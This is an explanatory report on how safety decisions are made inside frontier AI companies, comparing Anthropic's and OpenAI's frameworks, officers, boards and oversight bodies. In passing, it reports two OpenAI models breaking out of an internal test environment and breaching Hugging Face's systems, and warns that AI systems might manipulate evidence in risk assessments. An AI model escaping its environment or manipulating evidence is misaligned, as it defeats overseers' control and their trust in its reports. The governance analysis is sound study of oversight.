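# Who decides on safety inside frontier AI companies

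## What decisions does a safety framework leave to people inside the company?

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer explains how it assesses severe risks from its models and what it will do about them. These developers build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, and the risks are on the scale of a biological weapon or an attack on critical infrastructure. Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to write their own. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. California and the European Union now require large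 developers to have one.

Most frameworks call for stronger safeguards or a deeper analysis if a model reaches a capability threshold, which is a described level of ability. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring how people use it, limiting who gets access, and protecting its weights (the numbers that make it up) from theft. To apply a framework, someone has to make determinations, which are formal findings on whether a model has crossed a threshold or whether its safeguards are sufficient. Nearly all of these determinations are made by people who work for the company that built the model.

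### Why someone has to judge

Companies describe most thresholds in words rather than measurable quantities, so people inside the company have to judge whether a model has reached them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological threat, meaning help beyond what they could get with the tools of 2021. The comparable threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to "significantly help" people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use biological weapons.

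No company can ask volunteers to build a weapon, so companies test for indirect signs that a model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI runs automated tests on the stages of making a biological weapon, including how to troubleshoot laboratory work, and sets in advance the score at which it will suspect that the model has crossed the threshold. It can then order slower studies, such as laboratory trials or attempts by outside experts to draw out dangerous behavior. OpenAI still relies on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold.

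OpenAI treats any single test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find ways to get more out of it. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, says that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but passing them does not establish that it has. These two warnings are in tension, because a low score rules out a dangerous ability only if the testers got the most out of the model. Whether they did is a matter of judgment.

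Some companies try to write numbers into their frameworks instead. METR notes that xAI and Magic, a small coding company, rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* proposes a halt once models succeed half the time at tasks that take a person two months, as measured by an independent body. Anthropic moved the other way in October 2024, when it stopped naming its tests in advance because its most accurate tests changed too often.

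Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research contains numbers but still requires judgment. One way to meet it is for the pace of AI progress to double, so that a year that would have brought a ninefold gain in effective scale brings roughly an 81-fold gain. Someone must then decide whether it is "plausible" that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, caused a substantial part of the doubling. Anthropic revised this threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and conceded that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". A number makes a result harder to dispute, but someone still has to choose the number and the test, and may choose wrongly.

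### The five decisions

A framework leaves five questions to people inside the company:

1. Has the model crossed a capability threshold?
2. Are the safeguards sufficient?
3. May the company release the model, or use it internally?
4. What does an unclear rule mean?
5. Should the framework itself change?

A company may conclude that a model has reached a threshold, that it has not, or that the evidence doesn't settle the question. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached "Critical" in cybersecurity, the higher of its two levels. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. On September 1, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model had reached Critical. In February, OpenAI had similarly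 applied its High cybersecurity safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without "definitive evidence" that it had reached that level.

Both decisions were cautious, and nothing forces a company to make them. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic itself argued its earlier policy gave it a reason not to declare thresholds crossed, because doing so could lead to very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

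People inside the company must also judge whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Staff write a report that sets out the ways harm could happen, the safeguard against each, the evidence that it works and the risk that remains. The framework gives no figure for how much risk may remain. Zach Stein-Perlman objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) that without a stated level of assurance, the document "isn't much of a commitment". Anthropic asks for a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely, and admits that developers may differ widely on what good risk assessment looks like. Both companies also allow marginal risk analysis, the argument that a model adds little danger given what other developers already offer. The company must then also judge competitors'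 models, which it can see only from outside.

A company may find its safeguards adequate and still hold a model back, so someone has to decide separately whether to go ahead and accept the remaining risk. This decision comes up more than once, because companies also deploy models internally, using them in-house whether or not they ever release them. Harm can start there. In July 2026, two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, broke out of an internal test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training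 by reward).

Unclear rules matter when a release depends on them. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of launching it without the required safeguards against a model acting contrary to its developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that it owed those safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work unsupervised for long periods, which it believed the model lacked (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It called its own wording "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the safety report it had published with the model.

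In the framework's table of thresholds, the phrase about autonomy appears in the description of the risk but not as a condition in the column of required safeguards. The critics' reading is therefore closer to the literal text, though OpenAI's reading fits the danger that the safeguard is meant to address. The timing should worry an outsider more, because the company published its clarification together with the model that benefited from it.

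The Hugging Face breach started another argument over wording. Several experts said the models appeared to have reached Critical (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*). Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project thought so on a plain reading, but acknowledged that the phrase "of all severity levels" might require more serious exploits than the models had used.

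Finally, a company can change the rules. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Williams and Freund explain that with the first of these, the company stopped implying that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. Holden Karnofsky, who led that rewrite, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had always been able to revise the document. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached Critical. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it was still rewriting the framework on August 18, eleven days after saying it could not rule out Critical for Astra. Revision is often sensible, since much of the older text was guesswork about models that did not exist yet. But whoever controls revisions can also use them to avoid an unwelcome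 answer to any of the other four questions.

### Who takes part, and with what power

The same roles recur across companies under different names. An evaluation team tests the model and writes up the results. A safety advisory group of senior staff reviews that evidence and makes recommendations. A designated officer is responsible for carrying out the framework day to day. The chief executive usually makes or shares the final decision. A board committee oversees management on behalf of the directors. In rare cases, an outside trust independent of management has a say in who sits on the board.

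It helps to identify which of six kinds of power a person or body has over a given decision, because it is hard to tell from a title what its holder can stop.

| Power | What the holder can do | What happens if the holder objects |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Give a view before the decision | The decider may go ahead anyway |
| Approve | Give or withhold a consent that the decision needs | The decision does not take effect |
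| Veto | Stop a decision that would otherwise go ahead | The decision falls |
| Be notified | Learn of the decision, before or after it takes effect | The decision stands, unless the holder has some other power to use |
| Review afterwards | Examine a decision already made | The decision stands, unless the holder can also reverse it |
| Appoint or dismiss | Choose or remove the decider | The decision stands, but a different person may make the next one |

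If a release needs the board's approval, the company cannot go ahead until the board gives it, but if the board has only a veto, the company can go ahead unless the board objects. One body can also hold different powers over different decisions. Anthropic's board, for example, is normally notified once management has approved a report on the company's risks, but must approve the report itself when marginal risk analysis is a major part of the case for going ahead.

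### One imaginary model, from test to release

Suppose that a company has trained a model called Heron, and that its framework has a biology threshold much like OpenAI's: meaningful help to novices in making a known weapon. (The company, the model and all the numbers here are invented.)

The evaluation team starts with an automated test of laboratory troubleshooting. The company has decided in advance to look more closely at any model that scores 70% or higher. Heron scores 66%, then 73% after a team member gives it a search tool and more time. The team can only advise, but it writes the summary that everyone else will read. If the summary includes only the first score, the company may well not investigate further.

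The team reports both scores, and the safety advisory group asks for a proper study. Forty volunteers with no laboratory training attempt harmless procedures that resemble the dangerous ones, twenty with Heron and twenty with only the internet. Seven people in the Heron group succeed, compared with four in the other group, a gap that chance could easily produce. Some members of the advisory group conclude that nobody has shown Heron to be dangerous, and others that nobody has shown it to be safe. The group recommends that the company treat the threshold as crossed. If the group can only advise, the chief executive can still decide that the threshold has not been crossed. If that decision needs the group's approval, Heron gets the stronger safeguards.

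The engineers want to use the Heron model for their own work. The framework calls for safeguards "before deployment" but doesn't make clear whether that covers use by 3,000 employees. The designated officer decides that it does not, and the engineers start using Heron that afternoon. A board committee with a veto over internal use could stop them, but only if someone is required to tell the committee. An annual review might conclude that the officer misread the rule, which would help with the next model, but by then Heron would have been running inside the company for months.

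For the public version, the company adds a filter that blocks dangerous biology questions. Testers spend 200 hours attacking it and find one phrasing that gets through. Engineers close that gap, but nobody knows how many others remain. The advisory group recommends another month of testing. However, a competitor is about to launch, and the chief executive judges the filter sufficient and decides to release Heron. If the designated officer must also approve the release, that officer can block it alone. If the board committee has a veto, it has time to act if it is told a week before the launch, but if it is told the day after, it will be reviewing a model that the public is already using.

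The outside trust has no say over Heron. It can elect directors who would replace the chief executive, but that is slow. Still, a chief executive who expects it may decide more carefully.

A month later the chief executive proposes to raise the score that triggers a closer study from 70% to 80%, arguing that the Heron study took six weeks and settled nothing. The argument has some merit, but under the new rule a later model that scored 78% would not get a study, and the advisory group would have no results to debate. If the change needs the board's approval, the directors can ask for a better test before they give up the old one. If the chief executive can make the change alone, the advisory group can only advise against it.

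## Who decides at Anthropic?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) decide whether the company's models are safe enough to build and release. The RSO is the member of staff responsible for carrying out the company's safety framework. The two jointly approve the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months to explain what risks its models pose and why it is going ahead. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body outside management that can elect a majority of the directors, normally learn of the decision afterwards.

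Most of these rules come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest version, which took effect on July 8, but the trust's power to elect directors comes from the company's charter.

| Decision | Chief executive and RSO | Board | LTBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept an ordinary Risk Report and the plans that follow from it | Approve | Notified | Notified |
| Accept a Risk Report that leans heavily on marginal risk analysis | Approve | Approves | Approves |
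| Interpret an unclear rule | RSO decides | No stated role | No stated role |
| Choose outside reviewers for a Risk Report | Select, as management | Consulted | Approves |
| Change the policy | Propose | Approves | Consulted |
| Elect a majority of the directors | No role | No role | Elects |

### From draft to decision

A Risk Report goes through five steps:

1. Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft the report.
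2. Colleagues criticize the draft, looking for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
3. The chief executive and the RSO read the report and the feedback. They make the "ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate, and on any plans for development or deployment that depend on it.
4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the LTBT.
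5. Anthropic publishes a version of the report with some material removed.

The fourth step gives directors and trustees the criticism as well as the conclusion, so they can see where staff disagreed, but only after the decision has been made. The board still has its ordinary authority over management and could order the chief executive to stop, but it would have to step in on its own initiative.

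Anthropic doesn't explain what happens if the chief executive and the RSO disagree. The policy seems to require both to approve a plan, so either could block it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly counts both among the policy's "veto points" in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

Anthropic's internal critics now include its own model, Claude. The company's August *Risk Report* (2026) assesses whether its models might act against human intentions, and it contains Claude's review of that assessment. It would be unwise to give the review much weight. Anthropic itself warns that once models can automate AI research, analysts should consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence.

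A larger gap is that Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with each new model, so it makes many release decisions between reports. It must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analyzed publicly. If a model is used only inside the company, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

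Anthropic applies the five steps to Risk Reports but does not extend them to these separate analyses. Between Risk Reports, the rule that clearly applies is the RSO's general duty to approve relevant decisions. The next Risk Report must describe how the company decided to use any such model internally and whether that decision still looks reasonable. This requirement is useful, but the chief executive and the RSO approve that report too.

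Holding a model back is simpler, because the policy sets no procedure for a pause. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it may pause whenever it thinks fit, even if no rule requires a pause. In a November 30 essay, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Earlier that month the company had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report.

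### The Responsible Scaling Officer

The RSO has six listed duties, and Anthropic notes that the list is not complete:

1. Propose updates to the policy.
2. Approve relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the company's risk assessments.
3. Check that major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, are consistent with the policy.
4. Oversee how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work gets enough resources.
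5. Receive and address reports that someone may have broken the policy.
6. Make judgment calls on what the policy means and how it applies.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) has a lot of power for one member of staff. The RSO helps to write the rules, interprets them, applies them to a model and hears complaints about how the company applied them. With this arrangement, staff know whom to ask, and an officer who knows the policy well can answer a question in an afternoon. The risk is that a single mistaken reading of the policy can pass through every stage without anyone else having to agree with it. The one exception for complaints is that at least one board member must be able to receive a report about the RSO's own conduct.

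Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's seven co-founders, was the first RSO. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and the company's chief science officer, took over in October 2024. Anthropic does not name the officer in the policy, but Mowshowitz's 2026 account of version 3 lists the "CSO" among those with a veto, which suggests that Kaplan was still RSO then. His other job matters because a chief science officer helps lead the research whose risks the RSO has to judge.

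The policy also lacks a rule on who appoints or dismisses the RSO. Anthropic promises only to maintain the position. If the chief executive can replace an officer who refuses to approve a release, the refusal may only delay it. An officer whom only the board could remove would be in a much stronger position. Kaplan's standing as a co-founder may protect him in practice, but a successor hired from outside would lack that protection.

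### When the board and the trust must approve

Unlike in the ordinary procedure, the board and the LTBT must both explicitly approve the Risk Report when marginal risk analysis, the argument from what competitors already offer, plays a "major role" in a decision to move forward. Either body can therefore stop Anthropic from going ahead, a direct power that the policy gives the LTBT only in this case.

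The reason for extra scrutiny is that a company can use this argument to justify a model that it admits is dangerous, and every competitor can use it at the same time. Each may be right that its own model adds little risk, while the total risk keeps rising.

If Anthropic finds that AI systems like its own impose a high level of risk across the industry, and it justifies going ahead even *partly* by marginal risk analysis, its Risk Report must contain additional material, including a comparison with competitors, the benefits of continuing, and what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Board and LTBT approval is required only if that analysis plays a *major* role in the justification.

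Suppose a report justifies releasing a model on the grounds that its filters stop most dangerous requests and that two competitors already sell something equally capable. If the filters alone would have been enough, the comparison with competitors is a supporting point, but if the filters have known weaknesses, the case for release may depend mostly on that comparison. Reasonable people could read the same report and disagree about how much the comparison mattered.

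Anthropic does not specify who decides whether the role is major. The decision seems to fall by default to the RSO, who makes judgment calls on interpretation, and the chief executive, who approves the report with the RSO. These two could go ahead without anyone else's consent if they decided the role was not major. This matters even if they act in good faith, because drafters who know that relying on one argument would require two more approvals have a reason to rely on a different one.

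The same policy has a better rule for external reviews. Anthropic must arrange one if a Risk Report covers models that can automate AI research and the public version is "significantly redacted". A report counts as significantly redacted if any one of the RSO, the chief executive, the board or the LTBT thinks so. Anthropic could apply the same rule to marginal risk analysis by adding one sentence to the policy.

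### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can and cannot do

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) in 2023 so that people without a financial interest in the company would choose many of its directors. The trust holds Class T stock, which Anthropic created for that purpose. The share of board seats the trust could fill was to grow in stages as time passed and the company raised money. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors.

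Four of the five trustee seats were filled in October 2026, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The others are Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security.

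The trust's powers under the safety policy are mostly recent. On April 29, 2026, Anthropic gave it the right to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. The same update formally required regular briefings on model training, tests of dangerous capabilities, safeguards and risk analyses. Outside the safety policy, the trust also has a right to advance notice of certain important company actions (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023).

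The right to request a review may be more useful than it looks. Trustees without a technical background may struggle to challenge a long report by Anthropic's own experts, but they can ask independent experts to do it for them. The right would be much less useful if the trustees had to accept reviewers chosen by management.

But the LTBT cannot stop an ordinary release. It doesn't appoint the RSO, it cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, and the company only has to consult it before changing the policy. When Anthropic announced a new trustee, it described the trust's job as selecting directors and advising the board and the company's leaders, which are both slow ways to influence a release that may be days away.

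Even the LTBT's power over the board has been weaker in practice than on paper. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, describes the board as it stood in early October 2026. The LTBT could elect directors to four of the seven seats, but one of those four was empty. The three directors elected by other stockholders included Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president. The chief executive could break a tie, so Dario Amodei could have decided the matter himself if the trust's three directors had wanted to stop a release and the other three had not.

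### After the stock market listing

Anthropic went public in November 2026 and announced on November 20 that the offering had closed (Anthropic, 2026). On the first day of trading, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked in *As Anthropic Goes Public* who actually gets to say no when commercial interests and the company's mission conflict.

Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus for the offering, the LTBT rather than the new investors generally keeps the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors. These directors make up a majority of the authorized members of the board. That count includes empty seats, so the trust can lose its majority among the directors who vote if it leaves a seat vacant.

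The trust has no vote on matters that go to stockholders generally. On those matters, the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the voting power through a single share owned by their joint company. They also use that share to elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. If Kaplan is still the RSO, both people who approve Risk Reports are co-founders.

Lichtenberg explains that if most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, their votes are divided in the same proportions as those of public stockholders. The founders lose their share of the vote once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the joint company for 90 days. The trust's share does not expire, so its relative power should grow as founders leave.

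After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This fits the prospectus's description of a new class of stock for employees, which carries votes only on "certain limited matters", and Anthropic's statement when it set up the trust that large enough supermajorities of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The writer known as loops found no such mechanism in the company's pre-listing charter and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published. Outsiders therefore cannot check from the charter alone how many people it would take to override the trustees.

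Mowshowitz also considers the LTBT a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees' backgrounds support this view. The prospectus lists AI safety first among the trust's intended areas of expertise, yet the four trustees come from global health, national security, economics and physics. They may be well suited to choosing directors, but the marginal-risk exception also requires them to judge whether a technical argument about competing models holds up, which is a different task.

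### Which approvals have moved since 2023

Under version 1.0 of the policy, from September 2023, the board approved the evaluations before testing began. Anthropic ended this in October 2024 with version 2.0, when it stopped naming its tests in advance. It had already replaced the placeholder tests for autonomy named in version 1.0, although on one reading that required a formal update to the policy. Anthropic acknowledged this in 2024 in its public log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). The company thought the new tests were better, and they may well have been, but the change moved the choice of evidence from directors to staff.

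Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) already gave the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer the final decision on whether a model was safely below a threshold. If they chose to deploy it, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust "before moving forward". Version 3.4 requires them to share their decision "promptly" after they approve a Risk Report. Version 2.2 didn't give the board a veto, but unlike Version 3.4, it ensured that directors heard about a deployment while they could still stop it.

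In return, version 3 gave both the board and the trust a power of approval over such decisions when marginal risk analysis plays a major role. Version 2.2 required only that they be informed. The trust gained its powers over external review two months later. Whether this is a good exchange depends on how often anyone invokes the exception, which the chief executive and the RSO are most likely to decide.

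These two people also now answer a broader question. Under the old pause commitment that Williams and Freund describe, the main issue was whether the safeguards met a required standard. Anthropic must now explain in each Risk Report whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. People can disagree about that even if they agree on every test result, so the two approvers have more discretion than they would have had in 2023.

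### Which employees see the full report

Anthropic must share the unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees. Everyone else with regular security clearance gets a version with minimal redactions. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance received the unredacted version. Anthropic changed the rule because some information may be important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to share so widely, especially in a fast-growing company.

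These employees cannot approve or block anything, but they can compare the full report with the public one and raise concerns if the public version is misleading. It is hard to keep 200 people quiet about a serious omission, so the rule should discourage the most blatant omissions. It also gives the board and the LTBT a chance to hear about problems that management has missed or played down.

The July change has a reasonable security argument, since a detailed account of a model's weaknesses would help an attacker. But the minimum of 200 people is fixed, so it will cover a shrinking share of the staff as the company grows. Anthropic also doesn't specify who chooses them. A group drawn from several teams, including people who work on safety and people who don't, would be a better check than 200 people close to the decision.

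### Who can change the policy

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record what has changed, but it doesn't have to give the public advance notice.

Management cannot loosen the policy without the board's approval. How well this check works depends on who sits on the board, which gives the LTBT indirect influence. Its trustees cannot veto an amendment, but they can elect directors who would vote against it, if they fill the board seats they control in time.

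This procedure also makes some of the trust's powers easier to remove than others. Its right to elect directors comes from the company's charter, and loops found that before the listing nobody could convert the trust's special stock into ordinary shares without the trust's consent. Its rights to request an external review, approve the reviewers and approve a Risk Report under the marginal-risk exception exist only in the safety policy. The board could remove all three at a single meeting, after consulting the trustees but without their agreement.

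## Who decides at OpenAI?

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of senior staff, first reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), made up of directors of the nonprofit that controls the company, oversees these decisions and can stop a release.

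OpenAI has a weaker check inside management than Anthropic, because Altman doesn't need a second executive's agreement. Its check from outside management is stronger on paper, because its Safety and Security Committee can halt an ordinary release and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust cannot.

The rules come from three sources, which the table combines. Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, sets out who does what. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to terms with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that strengthened the SSC. In May 2026, it published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with new laws.

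| Decision | SAG | Chief executive or designate | SSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the Preparedness Framework cover this model? | Decides unclear cases | No stated role | No stated role |
| Has the model crossed a threshold? | Makes the finding | Has the final decision | Can review |
| Are the safeguards sufficient? | Assesses and recommends | Has the final decision | Can require more |
| Release the model | Recommends | Decides | Can halt |
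| Choose the members of the SAG | No stated role | Appoints | No stated role |
| Change the Preparedness Framework | Recommends | Decides | No stated role |
| Make a material change to the Frontier Governance Framework | May propose | May propose | Sees the change "for oversight" |

### What the Safety Advisory Group does

Specialist teams do the technical work that the SAG relies on. In a February update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described a preparedness team that forecasts and measures dangerous capabilities, research teams that work to make models reliable, and platform teams that monitor how people use the models.

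The SAG receives test results in a Capabilities Report. It can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper research. If safeguards are needed, the SAG then assesses a second report on how well they work. It can recommend deployment, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more limited release.

The SAG decides a few questions itself. It approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm and which OpenAI uses to derive its thresholds. It also makes the "final determination" when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. This matters because only covered models must go through the tests that produce a Capabilities Report.

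The authority of the SAG's other findings is less clear. OpenAI says the group determines whether a model has crossed a threshold, but under Appendix B the chief executive makes "all final decisions". The most natural reading is that a finding stands unless the chief executive overrules it.

OpenAI also asks the SAG to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This instruction has a practical case, because management is more likely to accept a narrow fix than a long delay. But a long delay is sometimes the right recommendation, and the SAG may hesitate to make it under this instruction.

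### One person, called "Leadership"

Appendix B assigns the final decision to "OpenAI Leadership", which OpenAI defines as "the CEO or a person designated by them". OpenAI sets no limit on whom the CEO may designate and does not promise to disclose who made the decision on a particular model.

This one person decides whether each deployment goes ahead, accepts any remaining risk and provides the resources to carry out the framework. The same person appoints the SAG's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, which Leadership can renew, and OpenAI expects the chair to rotate.

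OpenAI says it uses this system to keep experienced people while bringing in fresh perspectives, which is sensible for a group that assesses a fast-changing technology. Under the same system, a member who repeatedly recommends against releases can lose the position within a year without anyone having to dismiss them.

The chair makes any final decisions that the SAG needs. If five members wanted another month of testing and the chair did not, the chair could settle the matter, and the chief executive would receive a recommendation to release. Appendix B requires the SAG to give reasons for its recommendation but not to pass on dissenting views.

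OpenAI also rules out a "filibuster": the SAG cannot block a decision by failing to finish its review, because leadership can decide without the group's participation. The clause is useful in an emergency, when waiting for a meeting could be dangerous, but OpenAI does not limit it to emergencies. As written, it would also let a chief executive release a model before the SAG had given its view.

OpenAI has a separate fast-track procedure for rare cases when a severe risk develops quickly, such as when staff discover that a model is less safe than they thought. OpenAI can ask the SAG to process a report urgently, and its chair should coordinate an immediate response with Leadership. The procedure has no deadline in hours or days.

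OpenAI has since introduced a faster way to stop dangerous activity during training and testing. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that pages the safety, security and research teams when a model appears to have breached a critical security boundary. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. These employees can therefore stop a training run without waiting for Altman, but the announcement does not specify who may restart it.

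### Weaker rules on revisions and competitors

OpenAI's directors have less control over changes to the Preparedness Framework than Anthropic's directors have over changes to their company's policy, because Anthropic requires board approval and OpenAI's framework does not. At OpenAI, the SAG reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, which then goes through "the standard decision-making process", in which the chief executive decides.

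The contrast is similar for marginal risk analysis. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, but only if it meets three conditions:

- The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
- OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's.

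These conditions are stricter than a general promise to consider competitors carefully. The last one should limit a race to the bottom, since a company that follows it cannot become the least careful, though it could still lower its standards as its least careful rival does. However, the framework does not require the board to approve the adjustment, so the person who wants to release the model can also decide that the conditions are met. The October 2025 agreements may have closed this gap by giving the SSC an approval right, depending on how widely that right applies.

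### The board's power to reverse a decision

OpenAI (2023) published the first version of the framework as a beta in December 2023. That version gave the board the power to reverse leadership's decisions. The April 2025 version keeps this power and says the board may, "where necessary", reverse a decision or require a different course of action.

The 2025 revision changed how the board oversees management by giving a role to the SSC, which had not existed in 2023. The committee receives "visibility into processes", can review decisions and can require reports from Leadership. OpenAI also made the Capabilities Report and the Safeguards Report the main documents the SAG relies on. The revision therefore changed the flow of information more than it changed who makes the final decision.

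The directors can reverse a decision before a launch only if they know about it, and Appendix B does not guarantee that the SSC will hear about a release in advance.

The April 2025 text was still in force in September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign whose authors work for two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI. That August, OpenAI promised to revise the text, but it does not appear to have published a replacement since. As a result, the framework still describes the company as it was before its restructuring. It refers to "the Board", although OpenAI now has two, and leaves out the stronger powers that the attorneys general secured for the SSC.

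### How the Safety and Security Committee became independent

OpenAI's board created the SSC in May 2024, as the company began training a new frontier model. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model* lists its leaders as the directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. It was also badly placed to check Altman, who would have been reviewing decisions he had made as chief executive.

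After a 90-day review, the committee recommended that OpenAI make it independent. In September 2024 the company announced a new membership that did not include Altman, as Peters reported for The Verge. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, served alongside D'Angelo and Seligman.

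The committee's powers also grew. Company leaders would brief it on safety evaluations for major releases, and with the full board it would oversee launches and have the authority to delay a release "until safety concerns are addressed". The SSC thus had this authority seven months before OpenAI published the current Preparedness Framework, but Appendix B mentions only its rights to review decisions and obtain information.

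### What the attorneys general secured

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and until October 2025 the nonprofit controlled a for-profit subsidiary that did most of OpenAI's work. The company then turned that subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had been reviewing how the change would affect the charity, and OpenAI needed them not to object. They used this leverage to obtain a list of commitments.

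The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) makes the SSC a committee of the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, rather than of the corporation. It also gives the committee two powers over the corporation.

One is an "effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security, which the corporation and the nonprofit must establish by contract. The memorandum describes the right as consistent with existing practice, which suggests that the SSC was already approving at least some decisions before the restructuring.

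The SSC's other power is to require measures that reduce risk, including halting a release. It can do this even if "the applicable risk thresholds" in the Preparedness Framework "would otherwise permit release".

This could matter for dangers that the framework leaves out. In 2025, for example, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and chose to handle it through other policies. A model would therefore not cross any threshold by being unusually good at manipulating people, and the SAG might have no grounds to recommend against releasing it. The SSC could presumably still halt the release if manipulation counts as a matter of safety and security.

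Nobody outside OpenAI and the regulators can easily check where that boundary lies. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not publicly explained what it counts as a safety and security decision. The company also has not released the contract that creates the approval right, or the September 2024 board resolution that first defined the committee's authority. California's attorney general is entitled to copies of the contract and any material amendment.

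The attorneys general also tried to control why directors make these decisions. On safety and security issues, the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider the financial interests of stockholders. The same rule applies to members of the SSC.

But the rule covers directors, and Altman makes the first decision on a release as chief executive. He is also a director, so the rule binds him when he acts as one. It is much less clear whether it binds him when he approves a launch as chief executive, and it may not bind a designate who has no seat on the board. So the SSC may be the first body in the chain that clearly has to ignore how much money a launch is worth.

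### How independent the committee is from the company's board

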